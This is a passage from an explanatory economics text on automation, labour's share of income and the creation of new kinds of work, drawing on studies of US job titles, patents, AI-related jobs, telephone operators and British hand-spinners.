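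*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) illustrates its model with the making of a smartphone. Robots can take over assembly, and software can take over some of the office work needed to sell the phones. Its examples of new tasks include programming, customer service and the technical work that computer-assisted design makes possible.

Selling more phones, by contrast, would not raise labour's share. If sales double, firms need twice as much of every task, including the 45 that machines do, so total pay and payments for machines both double and labour's share stays at 55 percent. Buyers may shift their spending towards industries where people do more of the work, as the islanders did when garments became cheaper and they took more lessons. That raises labour's average share across the economy, but people do not regain any tasks in the industries that automated.

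Once a task is automated, it seldom returns to workers. Autor and colleagues argue that without new work, labour's share of income should therefore mostly fall and people should be confined to fewer and fewer kinds of work. Instead, the share has risen in some decades and fallen in others, and the variety of jobs has grown.

### Better tools and better machines

A better drill lets a construction worker drill faster but does not give the worker a new task. If builders do not want many more holes, they need fewer hours of drilling. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore warn against calling every technology that people work with "augmenting". A tool that raises workers' output in their current tasks can lower their pay when demand for those tasks is inelastic. In their model, by contrast, new tasks for people always raise pay and labour's share of income.

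Machines can also get better at work they already do. When a firm replaces old inventory software with a faster program, costs fall and nobody loses a task. In the model, such an improvement always raises real wages and has only a small effect on labour's share. The same spending on technology can affect workers very differently, depending on whether it buys a better version of an existing machine or a machine that takes over a task people still do.

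### Automation that saves little

In the example, output has to rise by 9.1 percent to make up for the five lost tasks. At the old wages, those tasks cost $5 of every $100 spent. Machines do them for 30 percent less, or $3.50, which saves 1.5 percent of all costs. Firms also use a little more of the tasks that have become cheaper, and the two effects together let the existing workers and machines produce up to about 1.8 percent more. If output rises from 100 to 101.8, people earn 55 percent of it, or 56, down from 60, so total pay falls by almost 7 percent.

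The table repeats the calculation for machines that save more or less on the same five tasks. Total pay was 60 before automation.

| Saving on the five tasks | Rise in output at first | Total pay at first | Total pay after investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 55.3 | 60.6 |
| 30% | 1.8% | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| 80% | 8.4% | 59.6 | 69.5 |
| 90% | 12.2% | 61.7 | 74.0 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but saves little, as in the first row of the table. A telephone menu that replaces a receptionist might be an example, if it is barely cheaper and callers like it less. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, explains that savings are large when the machines are very productive and the skills they replace are scarce. All four machines in the table displace the same number of workers, but only the one that saves 90 percent raises total pay immediately.

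The last column allows for investment. Machines now have more tasks to do, so firms buy more of them. If firms can keep buying machines at the same price, and everybody who wants a job has one, competition for workers pushes up wages until workers receive the whole saving. With machines that are 30 percent cheaper, the saving is about 1.8 percent of all costs. Wages make up 55 percent of costs, so they can rise by about 3.3 percent. Output ends up nearly 13 percent higher, but most of the increase pays for the extra machines.

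Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that firms can buy machines at a constant price. Therefore, if profit margins are the same in every industry, automation in their model raises the average wage once investment has caught up, by an amount that depends on how much it cuts costs. In the model, workers as a whole gain little from so-so automation even then, and they can lose in the meantime.

Some workers also lose out in ways the average doesn't show. Workers who lose tasks 41 to 45 look for work in the remaining tasks and push down pay there, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a ripple effect. Who loses depends on what the machines can do. Restrepo notes that spinning and weaving machines took over the work of skilled artisans, while robots and software have mostly replaced people in middle-wage jobs.

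A firm's accounts can make so-so automation look more impressive than it is. In the example, wages fall from 60 to 55 cents of each dollar of sales, so sales per dollar of wages rise by 9 percent, but costs fall by less than 2 percent. Restrepo therefore cautions against using sales per worker to measure productivity. A firm that sells more per worker than a rival paying the same wages uses more machines or more skilled staff, but is not necessarily more efficient.

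### American labour demand since 1947

To estimate the strength of these effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, broke down growth in total US pay per head of population. They inferred the tasks that machines took over and those that firms invented from each industry's labour share, because nobody keeps a full record of either.

They started with the growth of output per head, which would have raised total pay at the same rate if labour's share had stayed constant. They then allowed for the movement of output between industries with high and low labour shares. Within each industry, they estimated how much of the change in labour's share came from changes in wages and the price of machines, assuming that firms do not readily swap labour for machines. They attributed the rest to changes in which tasks people and machines do.

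When prices cannot explain a change in an industry's labour share over a five-year period, a fall counts as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. Suppose two industries each produce $100 of output, and labour earns $60 in one and $50 in the other. If labour's earnings change to $57 and $52 for reasons other than prices, the first industry contributes a displacement of 2.7 percent of total pay and the second a reinstatement of 1.8 percent.

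The results, in percent per year, were:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth of total pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |

The remaining small differences come from movement between industries and from changes in wages and machine prices.

In the four decades before 1987, new tasks made up for almost all the tasks that people lost, and pay grew about as fast as output. After 1987, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement slowed. The net loss of 0.35 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent of total pay over three decades.

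Growth in total pay per head slowed by about 1.2 percentage points. Slower output growth accounts for almost 0.9 points, and the worsening balance between displacement and reinstatement for about 0.3. So-so automation could help explain both, since it takes tasks from people without raising output much. But the decomposition doesn't test this, because its productivity effect includes every source of growth in output per head, such as better management or a larger share of the population having jobs.

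### Objections to the decomposition

The method measures new tasks only indirectly, through rises in an industry's labour share that are larger than wages and machine prices can explain. If an industry automates five tasks and creates five others in the same period, its labour share stays the same and the method records no displacement or reinstatement. Both figures are therefore likely to be too low, even if the difference between them is right.

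A labour share can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with tasks. When the bakery owner without a rival kept part of the saving, labour's share of the bakery's income fell. The method would record this as displacement, as it would if a union lost bargaining power and wages fell, or if a firm moved its assembly work abroad. In that last case people do lose tasks, but to foreign workers rather than machines.

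Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed these rival explanations in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021), which estimates how many tasks different groups of workers lost. They conclude that their measure mainly captures automation and, to a lesser degree, the movement of work abroad. They found that rising market power and the decline of unions did not play a major role in wage inequality. In the published version, groups that lost more tasks still had lower wage growth after Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for both factors. This makes automation a more credible cause of the changes in relative pay, but it does not establish that machines caused every fall in an industry's labour share in the 2019 decomposition.

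Acemoglu and colleagues went further in 2025 by measuring automation and new tasks separately. They divided Americans into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, and compared how the groups' hourly pay and hours worked changed between 1980 and 2016.

To measure automation, they predicted the fall in each industry's labour share from its adoption of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software. They then assigned the resulting loss of tasks to groups according to each group's earnings from routine jobs in that industry. To measure new tasks, they used the share of new job titles in official lists of occupations. They included mark-ups, the margins that firms add to their costs, as a separate factor.

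When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its pay fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent more new tasks, its relative pay rose by 8.5 percent and its hours rose by 26 percent. Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups and 53 to 68 percent of the differences in employment. Mark-ups and differences in productivity growth between industries mattered much less.

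The objection that new tasks are only a residual does not apply to these estimates, because the job titles come from outside the labour-share data. But the estimates are still associations, and the new titles may partly result from hiring. If demand for nurses grows for other reasons, for example, hospitals may hire more nurses and also divide nursing into new specialisms.

Automation, measured by robots, machinery and software, also explains only half of the differences between industries in how labour's share changed. Labour's share fell a lot in several transport industries, for example, although they bought few robots and only a little more specialised machinery and software. Because the comparison is between groups, it can't show how much automation raised or lowered all groups' pay together.

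### Does cheap labour encourage new tasks?

In the decomposition, new tasks kept up with automation for four decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model gives a reason why this might happen regularly, though it could have been luck. In the model, inventors automate tasks or create new ones, depending on which is more profitable. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces, which lowers the profit from further automation and raises the profit from inventing work that people can do.

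Suppose a firm pays people $10 to do a task that a new machine could do for $7, so automating it saves $3. If earlier automation has cut wages by 7 percent, people do the task for $9.30 and the machine saves only $2.30. The machine's inventor can then expect to earn about a quarter less from it.

Now suppose another task costs $10 with a machine, and an inventor has an idea for a better process that needs people and costs $9 at the old wages, saving $1. After the 7 percent wage cut, the process costs $8.37 and saves $1.63, which makes the idea much more attractive. As inventors switch from the first kind of project to the second, people get more tasks and their share of income recovers.

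In the model, these incentives can keep automation and new tasks in balance over the long run, with a stable labour share. This depends on several assumptions. One is that people are better than machines at the new tasks, at least at first, which AI systems that learn new work as fast as people do would undermine. Another is that using machines does not become too cheap relative to wages, because firms in the model would then eventually automate everything.

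New tasks restore the demand for labour only if inventors can switch from automating old tasks to creating new ones, and if creating new tasks doesn't become harder compared with automating old ones. If a few automation projects happen to succeed at once, labour's share of income falls and later recovers. But if automation becomes permanently easier, inventors keep doing more of it, and labour's share settles at a lower level. Large AI models might have this effect, because one model can automate tasks in many industries.

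The recovery also starts with a fall in pay relative to output, before inventors respond. In a version of the model with more and less skilled workers, inequality rises while the economy adjusts, both when automation speeds up and when firms introduce more new tasks. Less skilled workers lose tasks to machines, and the new tasks at first suit more skilled workers.

A short brief on the model by Acemoglu and Restrepo says there is no guarantee that the incentive to invent new tasks is strong enough, and American figures give some reason to doubt that it is. After 1987 workers lost tasks faster than they gained them, which should have made new tasks more profitable to invent. Yet the reinstatement effect was weaker than before, and labour's share of income has not recovered. Inventors may take decades to respond, or automation may have become easier over the same period and hidden their response.

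## How many people work in new kinds of job, and where do those jobs come from?

New tasks raise the demand for labour through the reinstatement effect. Nobody keeps a list of every task people do, so researchers have used the American government's lists of job titles to estimate how many people do new kinds of work, where that work came from and what it pays.

### Comparing lists of job titles

The US census asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Clerks then assign each answer to one of several hundred occupations, using an index of about 30,000 job titles. When clerks keep finding a title that fits no entry, Census Bureau managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The bureau revises the index about once a decade, so researchers can find new titles by comparing one edition with the next.

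The method comes from Lin (2009), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2011. Lin compared the census indexes of 1990 and 2000, and for earlier decades used the Labor Department's Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared editions of the census index from 1930 to 2018. These are some of the titles they found:

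| Edition | No obvious link to technology | Probably linked to new technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Acrobatic dancer | Operator of automatic welding machines |
| 1950 | Tattooer | Airplane designer |
| 1960 | Director of pageants | Textile chemist |
| 1970 | Mental-health counselor | Computer application engineer |
| 1980 | Hypnotherapist | Controller of remotely piloted vehicles |
| 1990 | Conference planner | Circuit layout designer |
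| 2000 | Amusement park worker | Artificial intelligence specialist |
| 2010 | Sommelier | Wind turbine technician |
| 2018 | Drama therapist | Cybersecurity analyst |

The bureau often rewords old titles, so a raw comparison would overcount new ones. For example, Autor and colleagues did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already in the index. They counted a title as new only if it added a specialisation, a method or tool, or a required qualification.

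A title can enter the index long after the work began. Restaurants had sommeliers before 2010, but too few for the bureau to list them separately. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. "Airplane designer" entered the index four decades later. The bureau also rarely removes titles, so the index can't show how many kinds of work have disappeared.

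### How many people hold the new titles?

The Census Bureau publishes the number of workers in each occupation but not in each job title. Lin therefore assumed that every title in an occupation has the same number of workers. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5 percent of its workers are counted as doing new work. With this method, Lin estimated that 8.5 percent of workers in 1980 had jobs not listed in the 1965 catalogue, and that 4.4 percent of workers in 2000 had jobs not listed in the 1990 index.

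In 2024 Autor and colleagues applied the same method to the whole period since 1940. They estimated that roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles that the bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

The method can be very inaccurate if some titles are much more common than others. Suppose an occupation has four titles, including waiter and sommelier, and only sommelier is new. The method then counts a quarter of the occupation's workers as sommeliers.

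Lin checked the assumption against a 1971 survey that recorded detailed titles. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of their workers in new titles, and new titles had slightly more workers than old ones. But only 3,885 of the 12,695 titles in the catalogue appeared in the survey. In the 1940 census, where Autor and colleagues could read the original answers, the number of people in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one.

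Autor and colleagues did not need the assumption in their 2026 study because they had access to confidential answers from the American Community Survey, a yearly Census Bureau survey, for 2011 and for 2014 to 2023. They used software to match the answers of more than 18 million workers to the most similar titles in the index. By this measure, 18.3 percent of workers held titles that the bureau had added since 1970, compared with 32.8 percent by Lin's method for the same period.

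| Occupation group | New work by Lin's method | New work by workers' own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Transportation | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All workers | 32.8% | 18.3% |

The gap is largest in sales, where the index lists many new titles that few people use. Newly added titles may also take years to attract workers, but Lin's method assigns them a full share of workers immediately.

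The 18.3 percent figure is probably somewhat low. The software counted an answer as new work only if its wording was close enough to a new title. An electrician who installs only solar panels but writes "electrician" on the form would count as doing old work. Any kind of work that became common after 2018 also counts as old, because the index has no later titles.

The 60 percent figure is probably much too high, because it comes from the method that overstated new work since 1970. If that method overstates new work since 1940 by the same proportion, the true share is about a third. A second rough calculation gives a similar answer. Eighteen percent of workers have job titles added since 1970, so another 42 percent would need titles added between 1940 and 1970 for the total to reach 60. In 1950, only 7.2 percent of workers had titles added in the previous two decades. At that pace, three decades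 would add about 11 percent, for a total of just under 30.

Both calculations are estimates. Titles from the 1940s have had a long time to attract workers, so the true share could be well above a third. Nobody has measured the share from workers' own answers, because the bureau changed its occupation codes so much between 1970 and 1980 that researchers cannot match recent answers to older titles. But there is no longer good evidence that most Americans work in kinds of job new since 1940.

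These shares also don't measure how many jobs new work has added to the economy. Many cybersecurity analysts would otherwise have had an older kind of job, and some new titles drew workers from the old titles they replaced. In the bakery town, the three bakers who took up new kinds of work would otherwise have had no job, but in a real economy it is hard to know how many people in new work would otherwise have had none.

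### From factories and offices to professions and services

Lin's method is more reliable for comparing where new work appears than for counting how many people do it. Both methods give a similar picture of how new work divides between occupations, with a correlation of 0.91. Workers' own answers, according to Autor and colleagues, confirm that its location has changed a great deal:

| Occupation group | Share of all new work, 1950 | Share of all new work, 2011–2023 |
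|---|---|---|
| Production | 26% | 6% |
| Clerical and administrative | 16% | 12% |
| Professionals and managers | 15% | 41% |
| Health and personal services | 12% | 16% |

From 1940 to 1980, new work was spread across occupations in much the same way as existing work. Factories and offices added specialities such as automatic welding, and occupations such as typist and machine operator gained both new job titles and workers. After 1980, few new titles appeared in the middle of the pay scale.

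New professional jobs made up for the whole decline in these jobs among graduates, while most of the replacement among people without a degree came from low-paid personal and health services. Somebody who left school at 18 in 1950 could often find new kinds of work in a factory or an office. Today the new kinds of work open to such a person are more likely to be in care or personal services, which usually pay less.

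### Patents that create work and patents that replace it

The 2024 study also tested whether new technology leads to new work. Autor and colleagues tried to tell augmentation from automation by comparing the text of every American utility patent from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of each occupation.

Their software converts each text into a set of numbers representing its meaning, so texts on the same subject get similar numbers even when their wording differs. It then measures how close each patent is to two descriptions of every occupation. The first is the occupation's job titles in the census index, which represent what it produces, and a patent close to them counts as augmentation. The second is its task descriptions in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which represent what its workers do, and a patent close to them counts as automation. For each decade, the researchers kept the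 closest 15 percent of matches and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails, for instance, counts as augmentation because it matched the occupation that includes fingernail technicians. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counts as automation because it matched the tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers. A patent for a "system and method for securing data" counts as both, because it augments the work of computer scientists and automates some of the work of office machine operators.

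The distinction is imperfect because many titles, such as "typist", name a task as much as a product. Occupations linked to many automation patents also tend to be linked to many augmentation patents, with a correlation of 0.74 after 1980. But elevator operators, typesetters and telegraph operators faced much more automation than augmentation between 1940 and 1980, while industrial engineers had much more augmentation between 1980 and 2018.

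An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained about 2 percent more new job titles over a decade. Automation patents had no clear effect on the number of new titles once the researchers controlled for augmentation patents.

This result could be circular because the researchers used job titles to identify augmentation patents. A new title such as "solar photovoltaic electrician" could itself create the match with a solar patent. When the researchers removed each decade's new titles from the text and repeated the analysis, the results were similar.

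Another difficulty is that demand can produce both patents and jobs. If people want more solar power, inventors patent better panels and firms hire solar electricians, even if the patents did not create the jobs. To separate the effect of patents from that of demand, the researchers looked for breakthroughs, defined as patents that resemble few earlier patents but many later ones. A breakthrough in a field leads to more patents in that field about two decades later. But active fields are no more likely than others to produce breakthroughs in the following decade, so the timing of breakthroughs is hard to foresee. The researchers then used only the differences in patenting that breakthroughs 20 years earlier could predict.

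The table shows the estimated effect of 10 percent more patents of each kind on an occupation over a decade. The researchers adjusted total pay for changes in who does the work.

| | New titles | Employment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation patents | +2.0% | +0.36% | +0.44% |
| Automation patents | No clear effect | −0.42% | −0.39% |

The percentages look small because they describe a 10 percent difference in patents, and occupations differ by far more than that. On these estimates, an occupation with twice as many augmentation patents as another would grow about 2.5 percent more per decade. Total pay rises more than employment, so augmentation also raises pay per worker slightly.

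The estimates assume that a breakthrough affects an occupation only through the patents that follow it. This may not always hold. For example, an early advance in computing could have increased demand for programmers even without any later patents.

The estimates also compare occupations within the same industry, so they can't show whether technology raised total employment. If augmentation leads people to become engineers instead of technicians, engineering grows by taking workers from another occupation. The same problem arises when researchers compare a bakery that has a new machine with a rival that does not.

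The combined effect of augmentation and automation patents on employment seems to have worsened since 1980. Before then, 10 percent more augmentation patents raised employment by about 0.52 percent per decade, compared with 0.28 percent afterwards. The loss from 10 percent more automation patents grew from 0.28 to 0.51 percent. The earlier estimates are imprecise, and Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new for firm conclusions about acceleration. But Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion using quite different evidence, labour's share of income.

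### Demand creates specialities too

Many new job titles have little to do with new inventions. People have long looked after fingernails, but "fingernail technician" became a listed occupation only when enough customers paid for the service. Workers have more opportunity and reason to specialise in a growing market than in a shrinking one.

Imports from China offer a test of how falling demand affects new kinds of work. From the early 1990s, they took sales from many American manufacturers for reasons that had little to do with American workers, such as rising Chinese productivity and lower trade barriers. Autor and colleagues found that occupations more exposed to this competition gained fewer new titles between 1990 and 2018, even after allowing for patents and changes in employment. The same occupations had not lagged behind in the 1970s and 1980s. Import competition therefore reduced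 the number of new specialities as well as existing jobs.

Occupations gained more new job titles where changes in the population's age mix increased demand. People of different ages buy different things, so the researchers could predict from population figures which industries would gain customers after 1980. Occupations with a 10 percent larger predicted gain in demand added 1.5 to 1.8 percent more new titles.

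Demand and technology create new work in different occupations. The age of the population helps explain new job titles among practical nurses, waiters, housekeepers and food preparation workers, whose occupations have few augmentation patents. Patents explain most of the new titles among electrical engineers and computer systems analysts.

Governments can also create the demand. During the Second World War, the American government paid for large factories to make military equipment. In 2026 Autor and colleagues compared counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not, leaving out neighbouring counties and the main manufacturing centres. From 1940 to 1950 employment grew about 10 percent more in the counties with plants. The share of workers in new work was the same in both groups in 1940, but by 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the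 counties with plants. In manufacturing the difference was 0.61 points. Almost all of the extra new work was in titles linked to technology.

Many of these jobs went to local people. In 1950, workers who had lived in a county since before its plant arrived were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be in new work than similar workers elsewhere, compared with an average of 5.7 percent. The effect is modest for a very large building programme, but it is evidence that public spending can influence which kinds of work appear, and where.

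### Who gets new work, and what does it pay?

New work often goes to different people from those who lost their jobs to machines. According to Autor and colleagues, an American with an advanced degree was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work between 2011 and 2023 than someone with only a high school education who was the same age and worked in the same occupation, industry and county. That is a substantial gap, given the average of 18.3 percent. White workers, women and city dwellers were also more likely to be in new work, and the self-employed were less likely.

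The differences by age are smaller. Within the same occupation, workers under 30 were the most likely to be in new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely, with a gap of only 0.8 percentage points. Across occupations, workers aged 30 to 54 were more likely than the under-30s to be in new work. Young people thus tend to take the newer specialities within an occupation, but they are not especially common in the occupations with the most new work.

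Lin found that new work was most common in cities that started the decade with many graduates and a wide variety of industries. In 2000 it was most common in Washington, the San Francisco Bay area, Raleigh-Durham and Austin. A worker who loses a job in a town with one large employer and few graduates is therefore far from most new work.

People in new work earned about 17 percent more than other workers in 2011–2023, but most of this gap arose because new work is common in well-paid occupations. They earned 2.7 percent more than others in the same occupation. After the researchers also adjusted for education, age, industry, county and other characteristics, the premium was 1.8 percent. In 1950 it was 1.4 percent.

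The premium was larger for new work linked to technology, at about 3.9 percent, compared with 1 percent for other new work. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the titles, and people who checked a sample of 100 agreed with it 95 percent of the time. The premium also depended on how long ago the title had entered the index:

| When the bureau added the title | All new work | Linked to technology | Other new work |
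|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.8% | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | 0.2% | −1.3% |

Autor and colleagues think the premium fades as more people learn the new work. At first few people can do it, so employers pay more for those who can. The figures fit this explanation, but they all come from the same years, so they don't show how pay for any one job title changes as it ages. The newest titles may instead pay more than the older ones ever did, though this is less likely because technology-linked and other titles show the same pattern.

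A plain-language summary by Autor and colleagues describes the technology premium as more persistent. The premium is larger at every age in the table, but it has almost disappeared among job titles from the 1970s.

Part of the premium may arise because more able workers choose new jobs. To test this, the researchers followed about 1.8 million people from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Workers who did new work in 1940 earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar workers who had not, after accounting for whether they were in new work in 1950. The difference shrank to 0.7 percent and became less certain when the researchers also accounted for earnings in 1940. Early experience of new work may bring a small lasting benefit.

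People who do new kinds of work are also more likely than others to do so again later. Of those in new work in 1940, 19 percent were in new work again a decade later, compared with 7 percent of everyone else.

### Jobs that AI has created

The census index doesn't cover AI jobs that appeared after 2018, so researchers have turned to job advertisements and online profiles. These sources record new titles sooner, but employers and recruitment companies choose the titles, and nobody checks whether a title describes a new kind of work.

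The largest counts are global or loosely defined. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) cites a LinkedIn count of 1.3 million new roles, such as AI engineer, forward-deployed engineer and data annotator, and more than 600,000 new jobs in data centres.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, counted only people in the United States who help build AI systems. They trained software to recognise these jobs from the duties in an advertisement, and applied it to all the American advertisements in a large database. For 2025, it identified 331,445 advertisements, or 0.8 percent of the total. They estimated that about 519,000 people did this work in March 2026, or 0.3 percent of American employment.

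The number of AI workers depends heavily on how they are defined. An earlier method from the same research centre, which counted everybody in certain occupations, would give nearly 28 million. Many of those people only use AI or do technical work unrelated to it. Even for data scientists, only 52 percent of job advertisements were for building AI.

The narrower estimate could also be too high. The researchers assumed that if a tenth of the advertisements in an occupation are for AI development, a tenth of its workers do that work, much as Lin did with job titles. But employers advertise a fast-growing speciality more often than its share of existing jobs would imply. The researchers also tested the software on only 108 advertisements. Since fewer than one advertisement in a hundred qualifies, even a low rate of false alarms would inflate the count.

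The job titles that the Census Bureau has added since 1970 employ an average of a little under 4 percent of workers per decade of additions. AI development so far employs less than a tenth of that share. The comparison is inexact because data scientists and software developers existed before the current AI boom, and because the AI figure leaves out people who teach others to use AI or label data for it.

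Growth rates can make small occupations look large. A forward-deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation and builds AI tools for it. The Next Web's *The seven new job titles that AI created* cites data from the job site Indeed showing about 19 times as many advertisements for this role in January 2026 as a year earlier. LinkUp, which sells data on job advertisements, reports a rise from about 300 to more than 5,000 in *Measuring the AI Hiring Shift*. But American employers have 7 to 8 million job advertisements open on a typical day, so this role accounts for fewer than one in a thousand.

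The role is also older than the AI boom. The software company Palantir popularised it in the 2010s, and Pave's *Five Jobs of the Future Riding the AI Boom* calls it "not an entirely new concept". Pave, which sells data on pay, found such engineers at 0.3 percent of the companies in its records in January 2023 and at 1.6 percent three years later. Titles such as "sommelier" entered the census index in the same way, when work that already existed became common.

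The pay is high, consistent with the premium for recent technology-linked titles. *Noise is Signal* (2026), which searches job advertisements for groups of similar jobs that official categories miss, cites posts for engineers who build large AI models at $150,000 to $200,000 at Apple and $200,000 to $246,000 at Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* reports that the growing AI roles require senior skills, pay six figures and do not suit entry-level workers. They are no easier for a displaced customer service worker to get. Some AI work, such as recording speech or writing examples from which models learn, has lower barriers to entry, but much of it is contract work.

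Many other "AI jobs" are familiar jobs under a new name. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, counted the American job titles for which at least five advertisements mentioned AI in the title. It found 159 in early 2023 and 822 in early 2026, about one title in twelve, and 63 percent of them were outside the technology sector. Examples include "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included". Employers may add "AI" because the job involves AI tools or because they want to look innovative to applicants.

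Autor and colleagues counted a job title in the census index as new if it added a specialisation, a method or tool, or a qualification. By that rule, testing driverless trucks would probably count as new work. A physical therapist who uses AI to write up notes is a harder case, because the tool is new but the treatment is the same. Counting such jobs as new would make AI seem to have created many jobs that already existed.

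Official lists of occupations have also fallen behind. In June 2026 the O*NET database had no category for AI safety researchers, whose work includes testing models for dangerous behaviour. *Noise is Signal* found 87 job advertisements in this field. *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title*, an article on the business news site PYMNTS, also describes AI safety and evaluation as new occupations, because modern AI systems created the problems they address.

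But an occupation without an official category may not be new and may not last. *Noise is Signal* also identifies prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models, as an emerging occupation without an official category. PYMNTS reports that companies once advertised prompt writing as a possible six-figure career, but that employers increasingly treat it as one skill within a broader job.

Job advertisements can't settle such cases because they record what employers ask for, not what people end up doing. Autor and colleagues suggest searching workers' census answers for new specialities instead of waiting for the bureau to revise its index. That would show sooner how many people still describe themselves as prompt engineers.

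## What happened to the people whose jobs were automated?

A list of new job titles can show what kinds of work an economy has added, but not whether people who lost their jobs to machines ended up doing any of it. Researchers have traced individual American telephone operators, and Swedish workers in recent decades, over time. They have had to rely on parish reports, cloth prices and piece rates to study the spinners and weavers of the Industrial Revolution.

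### Telephone operators

In 1920 an American who wanted to make a local call spoke to an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women had this job. The operators' work grew faster than the number of subscribers, because each new subscriber on an exchange could call everyone already on it. AT&T, which ran most of the system, therefore encouraged its local companies to install dial telephones and machines that connected calls.

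The local telephone companies switched to dial one city at a time, and similar cities sometimes switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used such gaps to measure the dial's effects in *Answering the Call of Automation*. They took the dates from company archives and local newspapers, and compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. They adjusted for city size because larger places tended to switch first. Young women's employment had followed similar paths in both groups in the decades before the switch.

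After a city switched to dial service, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as telephone operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. This figure applies only to that age group, although Autor and colleagues quote it for local operators in general. Older women kept more of the work because long-distance and emergency calls still needed experienced operators. Nationally, telephone companies employed 182,000 operators in 1930 and still had 153,000 in 1940.

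Women who were already telephone operators are hard to trace from one census to the next, because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross found about 27,000 of them in the next census by using a genealogy website where descendants had linked women's records under both names. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, then checked whether the gap between the two groups was different in cities that had automated.

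The table shows how much the switch changed operators' situations by the next census, in percentage points:

| | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before, if working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

These effects look small partly because only about a quarter of operators would have stayed in the job for ten years even without the switch, which cut that share by about a third. Women over 25 were the most likely to have made a career of it, and about half of those who lost that career were not working by the next census. For women aged 21 to 25, the fall in the share working is too small to distinguish from chance.

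Among operators who were still working, those in cities with dials had occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the occupations of those in cities without them. This figure compares the typical pay of occupations in 1940, when the census first asked about income, so it doesn't measure what any one woman lost. A U.S. Women's Bureau survey found that, of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back at the telephone company a year later and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices or on private switchboards. Many had spent time unemployed and earned less afterwards.

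Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and were as likely to have a job as they would have been without it. Among those who worked, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. The youngest more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less than operator jobs, while women in their early twenties more often took office jobs, which paid about the same.

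The estimate of no overall loss is not very precise. Its 95 percent confidence interval includes the possibility that every lost operator job left one more young woman without work, though that is close to the worst case in the interval.

Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, and the title "medical stenographer" dates from this period. Cheaper telephone calls did not create these jobs, because companies usually raised their rates when they brought in dials, so customers had no savings to spend elsewhere. Dialling also saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. This is good evidence for the reinstatement effect, although Feigenbaum and Gross reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations.

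The recovery also depended on the local economy. In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch. The women in the study also had more choices than many others, since AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.

### Hand-spinners

Before factories, British women spun wool, cotton and flax at home on a wheel. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the population, did this work in 1770. Nearly all were women, with some children. Many fitted it around farm work, so it brought in money when farms had no work for them. Spinning machines raised output per worker more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

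In 1851 the factory jobs that the new machines had created employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. Most former spinners, or their daughters, therefore needed some other kind of work. No national unemployment figures exist for the period, so Schneider gathered more than 200 written descriptions of the work available to women. The most useful came from three surveys:

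- Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information, and work for women was widely available.
- In 1797 the social commentator Frederick Eden found only a handful of places with little or seasonal work.
- In 1834, 1,563 parishes answered a government inquiry into poor relief. Fourteen percent had no work for women, and 34 percent had little or irregular work.

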